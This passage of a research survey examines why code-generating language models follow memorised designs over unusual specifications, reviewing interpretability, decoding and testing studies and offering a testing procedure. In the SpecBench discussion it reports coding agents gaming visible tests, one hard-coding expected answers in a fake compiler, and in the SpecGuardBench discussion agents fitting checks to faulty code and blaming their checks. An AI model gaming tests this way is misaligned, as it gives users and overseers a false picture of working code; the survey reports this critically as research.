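This failure can look just like a lapse into a remembered design when only the finished program is available. The agent's reasoning helps to distinguish the two. If it includes the correct option and a reason for rejecting it, the agent did not simply default to the familiar design. Both causes can still contribute, since the agent described merging as the "simplest implementation", and what seems simple to a model may well be what it has seen most often.

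### Hardware and network protocols

Circuits and network protocols would be good places to look for textbook designs that override specifications, since both fields have well-known standards and many local variants. Their specifications also have gaps. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), a plain-English description usually covers a circuit's purpose, while the hardware code has to define its behaviour in every clock cycle and for every input. Models fill the gaps with different assumptions and produce inconsistent circuits from the same text.

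*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in 5G, the mobile-phone standard. A correctly formatted message can arrive when the receiver is in a state the standard doesn't cover, so two compliant products may behave differently. A model that falls back on the usual behaviour in such a case breaks no rule, as with a request for just "the median".

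Few studies directly test models on a hardware or protocol specification that clearly requires something unusual. *NotSoTiny* (2025) notes that most earlier benchmarks for hardware code do nothing to keep known designs out of the test, so they can't show whether a model is generalising or recalling.

Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) come closer to answering this question in *RFCLLM*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how each of 16 internet protocols moves from one state to another. The models answered from memory alone, from passages of the official standard, or from a clean table of states. They did much better with the table than with the prose, and better with passages an expert had chosen than with passages a model had extracted, so dense text is an obstacle by itself. However, the standards were real, so a model's memory and the document mostly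 agreed, and the results can't show which one a model would follow if they conflicted.

In *SpecRead*, Huang and Liu (2026) introduced 171 errors, such as a changed number or an inverted rule, into specifications from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project. One error gave the encryption standard AES 9, 11 or 13 rounds of scrambling instead of the correct 10, 12 or 14. The only model tested, the small Ministral 3B, was asked to find the contradictions, not to build the altered circuits. It found and correctly located 48% of the errors, but also wrongly flagged 51% of the unaltered passages that looked suspicious.

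In this test, a model that remembers the real AES has an advantage, because the unusual number is a mistake. The missing test would make the same change a requirement. It would specify a cipher with 9, 11 or 13 rounds, say that the numbers are deliberate, ask for the circuit, and compare the output with both the modified cipher and standard AES. If the circuit matched standard AES, the model would have followed its memory instead of the specification.

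## What inside a model decides between memory and prompt, and can the balance be shifted?

When a model writes standard AES but the specification describes a variant, it has at some point given a familiar token a higher score than the specified one. In open models, researchers can trace where such a score comes from and sometimes change it.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, the state after layer ℓ is

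x<sup>ℓ</sup> = x<sup>ℓ−1</sup> + a<sup>ℓ</sup> + m<sup>ℓ</sup>

The term *a* comes from attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text. For example, it can carry a function's name from the documentation to the place where the model is about to write a call. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, each of which picks out different information. The term *m* comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, without access to the rest of the text. It behaves like a table of stored associations. When the state matches a pattern learned in training, the network adds the numbers that go with that pattern. After `if n % 2 == 0: return` in a median function, those numbers may favour the parenthesis that opens the usual average.

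After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because both parts add to the same state, attention can raise the specified token's score a lot and still leave it below that of a familiar token that started much higher.

The roles of attention and feed-forward networks overlap. A feed-forward network's output depends on the information attention has already brought in, and attention can also retrieve facts the model learned in training.

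### Heads that favour memory or context

Jin and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and switched off parts of the network to see how the answer changed. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 attention heads, the feed-forward networks mattered most in the early layers. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it carried information about the question and then about the candidate answers to the final position. When the model was about to answer Paris, stopping the final position from attending to "Rome" made Paris even more likely.

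Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers mainly supported the remembered answer, while others mainly supported the answer in the prompt. They called these memory heads and context heads. Across eight models, removing memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%, and removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. All eight models are now old, and the researchers did not test what else the removed heads did.

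A year later, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) showed that the two groups are less distinct than this suggests. Li, Chen and Tong found the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

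| Head removed (layer, number) | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four reversed their effect. What a head contributes depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so "memory head" describes a head's role in one kind of prompt, not a permanent function. The heads' effects also don't simply add together. In another test, meant to restore the remembered answer, changing one helpful head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12 and changing three raised it to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14.

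Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer model that learns to recall facts and to copy from the text. A single head can learn both tasks, and when a prompt triggers both, the answer depends on which association is stronger. Their method, JuICE, runs the model twice, recording the output of a few selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of that output in the second. On five sets of questions where the prompt should win, this raised Llama 3 8B's average from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for the method of Jin and colleagues. *Memory vs. Context?* also cautions, based on this work, that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

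Researchers also disagree somewhat about where in the model memory enters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) says a model can lose the context either because attention heads fail to retain it or because feed-forward networks overwrite it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that process images, with attention favouring the image and feed-forward networks favouring prior knowledge. Yet switching off the late feed-forward networks in GPT-2 XL had little effect. The models and methods differ, and I wouldn't expect one explanation to fit all the models.

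None of these experiments involved code. The closest evidence on attention in code models comes from *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2024). In the five models it tested, the share of attention on the user's prompt fell as the program grew longer. Programs that failed their tests were also longer, averaging 622 tokens against 390 for those that passed. This could help explain why a model follows a rule at the start of a long program and breaks it later, though harder tasks also need longer programs. Attention to a word is an uncertain guide to a model's answer. When Bae and colleagues compared attention patterns with models' answers about capitals and medallists, the two often failed to match.

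### Reading a conflict from the hidden state

Bae and colleagues also asked whether a model's hidden state reveals a conflict. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the state *h* from one layer:

P(conflict) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight in *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the language model. If such a simple rule can separate two kinds of prompt, the information that distinguishes them must be present in the state in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

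When the probe was trained and tested on questions, its accuracy rose from about 67% at the first layer to between 97% and 99% at the last. About 67% of the question data were conflicting statements, so a probe that always guessed "conflict" would have matched the first-layer score. When the probe was trained and tested on code, it reached 100% in the middle layers of all three Llama 3 models.

It isn't entirely clear what the probe detected. Bae and colleagues describe it as showing whether an answer relies on memory or on the prompt, but their code data consist of 234 conflicting and 234 true statements. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise a prompt that contains a contradiction, which is easier than predicting whether the model will follow its memory or the prompt. A model can detect the contradiction and still write the old function, as these models usually did.

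A harder test is whether a probe trained on questions about capitals and medals also works on code. Mostly it did not. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%, and accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers of all three models. The exception was a group of layers in the 8B model:

| Layer of Llama 3 8B | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on code | 50.00% | 56.48% | 63.07% | 80.65% | 72.66% | 50.00% |

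The 80.65% in the paper's abstract is the best result from the 8B model's 32 layers, so it will look good partly by luck. The rise and fall in accuracy across neighbouring layers makes pure luck less likely, but those layers have similar states, so their results aren't independent confirmation. A more flexible probe scored 50.04% at layer 20. In layer 23 of the 3B model, the linear probe scored 28.41%, far worse than guessing. Reversing all its answers would have given 71.59%, so that layer did contain relevant information, but the pattern the probe learned from questions was mostly reversed for code.

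The published error margins don't help, because they are identical for the linear and the flexible probe in every row, which looks like a copying mistake. A fair estimate would require choosing the layer using one part of the code data and measuring accuracy on the rest.

Many of the near-chance results are exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe scores if it gives every code prompt the same label. That can happen when the weights separate the two classes well but the constant *b*, fitted to questions, puts the dividing line in the wrong place. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a general signal of conflict and fairly weak evidence against one.

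### Steering the hidden state

If a direction in the hidden state marks a conflict, pushing the state along that direction might change the answer. Bae and colleagues subtracted the average state on ordinary prompts from the average on conflicting ones, kept the part that lay along the probe's direction, and called the result *s*. While the model wrote its answer, they added *s* to the state or subtracted it:

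h′ = h ± s

Steering counted as a success when it switched the model's answer to the intended side, memory or prompt. Prompts where the model was already on that side were excluded. With a probe trained on questions and applied to code, steering the 8B model succeeded in 12.6% of cases. The abstract calls this an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline, but the results list 12.6% as the success rate itself and give no baseline.

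The average also combines two different success rates. Steering towards memory worked in 25.0% of cases, while steering towards the prompt, which is what someone with a specification needs, worked in 9.2%. Steering with a probe trained on code did not do much better for this model, moving 10.5% of answers towards the prompt on one set of exercises and 5.7% on the other.

The missing baseline matters because, in the experiments with a removed function, a program counted as following the prompt if it lacked that function. A push in a random direction could also produce such programs by garbling the code. A better measure would count only programs that avoid the function and still pass their tests.

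### Context-aware decoding

Another approach leaves the hidden state alone and changes the final scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the context *c* and once without it. They then favour tokens that the context made more likely. If *x* is the request plus everything written so far, the new probability of a token *y* is

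p̃(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]<sup>a</sup>

The fraction is above 1 if the context raised the token's probability and below 1 if it lowered it. The number *a* sets the strength, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p̃(y) = (1 + a) log p(y | c, x) − a log p(y | x) + constant

The logarithm of a probability is the model's score for the token minus an amount that is the same for every token. Those amounts disappear when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves

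adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

This example has only two options, a library's old call and the new call that replaced it, with *a* = 0.5 and invented scores.

| | Without documentation | With documentation | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old call | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| New call | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 |
| Probability of new call | 5% | 38% | 68% |

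The documentation had a large effect, cutting the old call's lead from 3 points to 0.5, but the old call was still ahead. Context-aware decoding amplifies that 2.5-point shift. Here it adds half of the shift again, which puts the new call ahead by 0.75 points. Any *a* above 0.2 would have put the new call ahead.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on summarization and question answering. On questions whose passages contained a substituted answer, it raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. On another test set, it raised the same model's score from 25.8% to 50.6%. One prompt in that set required a quote that began "Better late than" and ended in "early". Ordinary decoding gave "never", and context-aware decoding gave "early".

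Tian and Zhang arrived at the same formula from a different starting point and tested it on code, which the work described above did not do. Their method compares the full prompt with a version in which blank tokens replace the important words, and their strength setting equals 1 + *a*. They tested six code models on six benchmarks. The largest gain was 12.9 points, from 75.6% to 88.5%, for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on a standard set of Python exercises. Gains on two harder benchmarks averaged less than 2 points.

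The method ran only after a first attempt had failed a test, so it could not break programs that already worked. The unmodified models got no second attempt, which makes the gains look larger. None of the exercises was designed to conflict with the model's memory. The results show that giving the prompt more weight can help with ordinary coding, but whether it makes a model use a redefined `median` remains untested.

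### When more weight on the context does harm

The formula does not depend on whether the context is right. If the documentation in the example were for the wrong version and the old call were correct, the same calculation would raise the chance of an error from 38% to 68%.

Irrelevant text can also do damage, because context-aware decoding would amplify the model's reaction to it. A context with no bearing on the next token should leave both sets of scores equal, so that the adjustment changes nothing, but *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study of six models in which an unrelated passage made them abandon an answer they knew in over 60% of cases.

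Code has a further problem, because most of its tokens are brackets, commas and variable names on which memory and documentation agree. Suppose a closing bracket is correct and scores 8 with or without the documentation. A comma scores 0 without it and 6 with it, because the documentation lists more optional arguments. Ordinary decoding gives the bracket a probability of 88%. With *a* = 0.5, the bracket stays at 8 while the comma rises to 9, so the bracket's probability drops to 27% and the model will probably add an unwanted argument to the call.

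Jiang and colleagues observed similar failures in their question-answering tests, even when the context was correct. With *a* = 1, context-aware decoding cut Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions from 31.6% to 14.8%. When asked which country has the most pyramids, the model gave "Sudan" but then copied the rest of the sentence. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon, giving "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming, and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. A few extra words may be acceptable in a graded answer, but they would stop code from compiling. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) presents a later variant designed to prevent such losses. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which appeared in November, also revises the basic method.

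In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a conflict-aware method that can move in either direction. They write the new probability as

q(y) ∝ p(y | x)<sup>1−τ</sup> × p(y | c, x)<sup>τ</sup>

With τ = 0 the model uses only memory, and with τ = 1 it decodes normally. Context-aware decoding keeps τ fixed at 1 + *a*, above the normal setting. The new method chooses τ for each token by comparing the probability of the model's most likely token with and without the context. If that probability is higher with the context, τ goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further τ moves from 1, by at most 1 in either direction.

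On questions where the context was wrong and memory right, accuracy rose from 1–5% under ordinary decoding to 16–33%, depending on the model, so the models still got most of these questions wrong. Where the context was right and memory wrong, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 75.0%, while the other three models lost 2 to 4 points. All the tests used English questions, and none used code.

When the prompt contains a specification, the rule can work against the user. In the example with two calls, the model gives the old call the higher probability both times, 95% without the documentation and 62% with it. The method treats this drop in confidence as a sign that memory is more reliable, so it sets τ to about 0.87, which lowers the new call's probability from 38% to 30%. The stronger the model's habit, the more likely the method is to favour memory over an unusual specification.

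All these decoding methods need the model's scores for each token. Jiang and colleagues note that theirs can't be used with services that return only text, such as GPT-4 and Claude.

### Turning down stored knowledge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, weaken the model's memory instead of strengthening the prompt. They found that when Llama 3 8B's answers contradicted a supplied passage, more units were active in the feed-forward networks of certain middle and late layers than when its answers agreed with the passage. They switched off the feed-forward networks in the eight layers with the largest difference, a quarter of the total, and then trained the model to rely on passages.

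The two measures are how often an answer contained what the passage supported and how often it contained the model's own earlier answer. Both are averages over the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, the paper's own benchmark, and the three parts of ConFiQA, whose passages contain deliberate falsehoods.

| Llama 3 8B | CoFaithfulQA: passage / memory | ConFiQA: passage / memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% / 10.9% | 15.2% / 25.7% |
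| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% / 6.8% | 67.1% / 9.3% |
| Fine-tuning with altered passages | 69.2% / 6.9% | 71.0% / 9.7% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% / 6.2% | 69.8% / 8.6% |

ParamMute gained 6.2 points on the first benchmark and 54.6 on the second, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of both gains. Training on altered passages did slightly better on ConFiQA. Switching off the networks had a smaller, separate effect. Without that step, the share of remembered answers on CoFaithfulQA rose from 6.2% to 7.0%.

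The researchers did not try the method on code, where I expect it would harm performance more. A model needs little except the passage to answer a question from it, but writing a program from a specification also requires the grammar of the language, the standard library and many small conventions that the document leaves out. Even on questions, far fewer answers used the passage when the researchers switched off ten layers instead of eight.

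### Training models to follow the context

Training can reward a model for following the prompt without showing it what to write. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with passages that contained a substituted answer. They rewarded responses that included the substitute and not the original, and penalized those that included the original or neither answer. Other terms penalized endless repetition and drifting too far from the model's former style.

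Training with rewards raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 46.0% to 94.9% on new questions of the same kind, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 92.4%. The original answer almost never appeared. But on a different test of conflicts, with multi-step questions, the reward-trained model's score fell from 73.5% to 64.9%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 4.6 points, compared with 7.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to rely on passages of one kind without becoming better at using text in general.

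The reward also teaches the model to accept any passage, true or false. Reward-based training for code could avoid this by mixing specifications the model should obey, even when they look strange, with descriptions of existing code it should check.

*ReCode* used rewards to teach models to follow library updates. *To See is Not to Master* trained a model on the interface, which directly changes its memory. In the earlier example, enough practice with the new call would raise that call's score without documentation from 0 to above the old call's 3.0, and the conflict would disappear.

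The problem would then reappear for anyone whose project still uses the old version, since the model would now tend to write the new call. Each later change would also need more training. That may be worthwhile for a library that thousands of programs depend on. A single design document with its own definition of `median` provides few training examples, and a model trained on it might start writing code that returns the lower of the two middle values in projects where their average was correct.

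## How can people who generate code from specifications keep memory from winning?

Someone generating code from a single design document usually can't retrain the model or adjust its token scores, but they control the specification, the request and the tests, so the five steps below work on those. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently never the whole sequence, and some steps rest on inference.

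### Step 1: list the departures

The specification's author needs to know where the design differs from what the model would write anyway. One way to find out is to ask for the function several times in a fresh session, without the specification, and run the results on a few inputs. For `median`, the comparison would probably look like this:

| Input | Model without the specification | Specification |
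|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 3] | 3 | 3 |
| [1, 3, 3, 9] | 3 | 3 |
| [1, 3, 5, 9] | 4 | 3 |

Only the last row shows a departure, so the list has one entry: for an even number of values, return the lower of the two middle ones. For a larger design, such as a cache or a paper-review system, the author can ask the model to describe a typical one and compare the answer with the design document.

No experiment shows that making such a list improves the code. The closest support comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that short rules distilled from release notes helped models repair programs, while the raw notes hindered them.

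The author can't leave the list to a tool that documents existing code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested OpenWiki, which writes documentation for coding agents from a codebase. In one task, its pages accurately described the existing code, but the agent did no better than with no documentation because the code didn't yet contain the behaviour it had to produce. If a project's code still averages the middle values, such a tool would document that behaviour.

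### Step 2: give each departure a signature, an example and the behaviour it replaces

The entry for the median could look like this:

```text
median(xs: list[float]) -> float
Sort xs and return the middle value. If xs has an even number of
values, return the lower of the two middle values.
Example: [1, 3, 5, 9] -> 3
Replaces: averaging the two middle values, which would give 4.
This difference is deliberate.
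```

There is reasonable evidence for including the signature and example. In the library experiments of Ashik and colleagues, full documentation, which includes both, raised adoption and executable rates, although they didn't test the parts separately. Similarly, the system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds a library's official pages, keeps the import lines and short usage examples, and removes material that is outdated or irrelevant to the task before the model writes code.

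The last two lines of the entry are an inference. They should stop a model from treating the definition as the user's mistake and quietly correcting it, but they also risk putting the familiar behaviour into the prompt. In *AlgoBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash reused an old algorithm far more often when the prompt contained the original problem. Describing the old behaviour and its result in one line therefore seems safer than pasting in its code.

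### Step 3: decide whether to rename

Keeping the name `median` but giving it a new meaning is the riskiest choice. Models did badly with operators whose meanings had changed, and misleading names harmed their code more than neutral ones did. A neutral name such as `method1` weakens recall but doesn't describe what the method does, so the specification has to.

Sometimes a familiar name already has the specified meaning, as Python's `median_low` does here. Using that name makes what the model remembers match the specification. The model may call the library function, which would be correct.

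This is also an inference, and it depends on there being an existing name that fits exactly. A loosely related name may be worse than a neutral one, since models in the completion experiment by Shen and colleagues did worse with synonyms than with placeholders.

If other code already calls `median`, the author can have the model write `median_low` and then rename it to `median` with an ordinary refactoring tool. The tests have to use the new name too. The code also needs a comment explaining the unusual meaning, because the next model to edit the file may otherwise treat the function as an ordinary median.

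### Step 4: ask for a check against the specification

Ashik and colleagues added a self-check to their prompts. After writing the code, the model had to check that the removed function didn't appear, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that it hadn't invented any arguments, and that the code was valid Python. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the code. The table shows average executable rates for the 11 models.

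| Change | Documentation only | With reasoning and self-check | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 77.2% | 78.9% | 2.1% |
| Modified | 58.2% | 67.9% | 16.8% |
| New | 63.7% | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Average of the three | 66.4% | 73.9% | 11.3% |

The overall gain was 7.5 percentage points, or about 11% in relative terms. Most of it came from the self-check, since step-by-step reasoning alone raised the average only to 67.9%.

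A few models account for much of the improvement. On new functions, the four DeepSeek-R1 models rose from 44% to 71%, while the other seven rose only from 75% to 77%. On modified functions, CodeLlama-13B rose from 14% to 64%, and the other models' average rose from 62.6% to 68.3%. The models are old, and the rate measures only whether a program ran, so a median function that computed the mean would have passed.

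*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to explain and repair code tended to assume it was faulty and made unnecessary changes to correct programs. Its alternative prompt has the model first list what the code must do, including edge cases, then check the code against each item before giving a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found that changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error but increased another, so a prompt that makes a model reject correct code less often may also make it accept faulty code more often.

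For the median, a request along these lines would combine both ideas:

```text
For each departure in the list:
1. Quote the line of code that implements it.
2. Run the example and give the result.
3. Look for the replaced behaviour anywhere else in the program.
Report your findings before you change any code.
```

The second item protects best against memory because its result comes from running the program. A model that only reads its own code may not flag `(s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2` as wrong. The third item matters in larger programs, where another module might call `statistics.median` directly.

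### Step 5: test inputs that tell the two versions apart

Suppose the model still writes the familiar function under the new name:

```python
def median_low(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return (s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2
    return s[n//2]
```

It passes every test in this suite:

```python
assert median_low([7]) == 7
assert median_low([5, 1, 3]) == 3
assert median_low([2, 2]) == 2
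assert median_low([1, 3, 3, 9]) == 3
```

The suite looks reasonable. It has lists of odd and even length, one of them unsorted, and it runs every line of the function, but none of its inputs is discriminating. These tests catch the error:

```python
assert median_low([1, 3, 5, 9]) == 3   # average 4, upper value 5
assert median_low([8, 2, 6, 4]) == 4   # average 5, upper value 6
```

A test input can catch one version of this mistake and miss another. For [1, 2], the correct result is 1 and the average is 1.5, so the function above fails the test. But if the model averages with Python's whole-number division, `(1 + 2) // 2` is also 1 and the test passes. Using middle values at least two apart avoids this.

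Before relying on a test suite, its author can run it on the version they want to exclude. Here that takes one line, `median_low = statistics.median`. If the suite still passes, it can't distinguish the two behaviours.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much a single well-chosen input can add. They collected 73 tasks based on changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite, mostly ones that altered results without causing an error. For example, a newer version of Python's `sum()` returns a more accurate total, which may no longer match the one stored in a company's ledger. A correct repair had to produce the old results in the new version.

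The researchers built and ran every possible repair from a set of prepared code fragments. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, which the researchers wrote from the release note, cut this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only about 1% of the correct repairs. In a second experiment, three models wrote whole programs. The table covers the wrong ones that ran without an error on the typical input.

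| Model | Accepted on typical inputs | Accepted with the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain, but those it did write were harder to catch. One extra test per departure may therefore not be enough for a strong model. When the researchers added wrong repairs designed to match the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of them still passed even with the extra input.

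A coding agent that sees the tests may write code that fits them too closely. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked individual features, while the hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Measured by the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in system size.

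Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to gaming the tests. Some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the expected answers in a table. But features that work alone and fail together are also a common kind of bug. In either case, it makes sense to hide from the agent some of the tests that distinguish the specified behavior from the familiar one, and to test that difference where other code relies on it. For example, a hidden test could check a monthly report that calls the median function on groups of even size.

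### Why a model's checks can repeat the error

A second model asked to review the code may miss the same errors, because it probably learned the same typical implementation. In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues showed in *Judging Against the Reference* how prior knowledge can distort grading. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false answer. A judge that followed its instructions should have accepted candidates that matched the false reference and rejected those that gave the true answer.

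These are the shares of correct judgements on SciQ, a set of science questions. The replacement was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong answer.

| Judge | Random: original / replaced | Plausible: original / replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% / 49.8% | 99.1% / 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% / 49.3% | 91.7% / 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% / 85.2% | 99.2% / 95.7% |
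| GPT-5 | 97.6% / 95.3% | 99.4% / 98.1% |

Half the candidates matched the reference, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that agreed with the false reference. When the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges understood the task but let their own knowledge override the reference.

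Prompting helped only partly. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Lee and colleagues describe substantial losses for every judge, yet GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so a recent model may be a much better judge than these averages suggest. The study covers only questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether a judge would reject a correct lower median for the same reason.

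A model that writes executable checks has a different weakness. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gave four coding agents 291 requirements from 13 real Python projects. For each requirement, the agent also saw the project and an implementation. It had to write test inputs, along with checks that accept any program that meets the requirement and reject any that doesn't.

The researchers ran the checks on a correct implementation, one that broke the requirement but passed the project's original tests, and other versions that met the requirement. A set of checks counted as faithful only if the faulty implementation failed and all the others passed. For the last column, the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agent the faulty implementation.

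| Agent | Caught the faulty code | Rejected correct code | Faithful | Faithful on 100 tasks: shown correct / faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% / 46% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% / 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% / 28% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% / 39% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Many checks included requirements that weren't in the specification. For example, a check on the median might require an integer because the implementation happened to return one.

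The last column matters most for memory conflicts. The agents were told to treat the specification as the standard, but they often wrote checks that matched the behaviour of the code they saw. If a model writes a median function from memory that averages the two middle values, and an agent then writes checks with that code in view, the checks may expect 4 for [1, 3, 5, 9] and so pass the incorrect code.

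When their checks rejected the faulty implementation, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually attributed the rejections to errors in the checks. Opus 5 caught 33% of the faulty implementations on those 100 tasks, down from 66% when it had seen correct code. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually correctly attributed the rejections to the code, but they also wrote more checks that rejected the correct version.

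Zhong and colleagues also replaced the agents' test inputs with ones known to expose the fault. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the checks still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before. This is compatible with *Accepted but Wrong*, where one new input accounted for most of the difference, because the expected results in that study came from running the old program and so were right from the start. In SpecGuardBench, the agent had to work out what the code should do.

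A person should therefore write the expected result for each departure from the usual behavior. For the median, working out that [1, 3, 5, 9] should give 3 takes a few seconds. A model can suggest further inputs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, GPT-5.6-luna saw only the release note and the visible requirements, and suggested up to three inputs per task. These cut the share of wrong repairs that were accepted to 7.0%, close to the 6.5% achieved with the researchers' own inputs.

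The same model was worse at judging which inputs were relevant. It also marked whether each input still required the old result, and was often wrong about the inputs that revealed the change. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs it had marked as binding, the tests accepted 15.7% of wrong repairs.

Using a different model to write the tests may matter less than using a stronger one. In an exploratory comparison by Chen and colleagues, tests from GPT-5.6-luna worked best, and models did no worse with their own tests than with another model's. Giving the test writer the specification and hiding the generated code also seems sensible, but SpecGuardBench didn't measure how much this would help because its agents always saw an implementation.

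### When several versions agree

Another way to check a specification is to generate several programs from it and see whether they behave differently. Bing and Li (2026), in *SpecLens*, do this for circuits written in the hardware language Verilog. Their system works in four stages:

1. A model lists the behaviours that the specification requires and writes eight circuits from it.
2. For each required behaviour, it writes input signals that should exercise it. A simulator runs all eight circuits and groups those with identical outputs.
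3. If there is more than one group, the model compares the outputs of the two largest groups with the specification, picks the better match and writes a constraint to rule out the other behaviour.
4. The model writes eight new circuits with the constraint. The system keeps the constraint only if their outputs disagree less than before.

It measures disagreement as entropy. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of circuits in group k, then

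H = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

H is 1 when eight circuits split evenly into two groups and 0 when all eight fall into one group. With the 2025 model o3-mini, SpecLens solved 86.2% of the problems in a standard benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 82.6% for a prompt with two worked examples.

The method can show that a requirement is unclear to the model. Suppose a prompt specifies only "the median", and five of eight programs average the two middle values while three return the lower one. H is then about 0.95, and the author can see that the prompt needs to define the median for lists of even length.

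Agreement is much weaker evidence. If all eight programs average the two middle values although the specification requires the lower one, H is 0, and SpecLens would find no unclear requirement and choose one of the eight at random. The programs aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same parameters. Using several models would help somewhat, but they were trained on much of the same public code.

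The rule for keeping constraints could have a similar problem. If the model picks the familiar behaviour as the better match, the system would keep a constraint that moves every circuit to that behaviour, because that also reduces the disagreement.

Bing and Li found this kind of shared habit in an arithmetic circuit with an operation called LUI. The specification required the upper 16 bits of an input, but ordinary prompting often produced circuits that fitted the benchmark's tests instead. When they changed the specification to require the upper 8 bits followed by 8 zeros, all three ordinary prompting methods still frequently produced the original version. They report that SpecLens followed such local changes more closely, but they don't say how often each method reverted.

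Comparing the programs with the familiar version as well as with each other would catch this. If all eight give the same answer as `statistics.median` on [1, 3, 5, 9], that is a warning, even though they agree with each other.

### Instructions and documentation for coding agents

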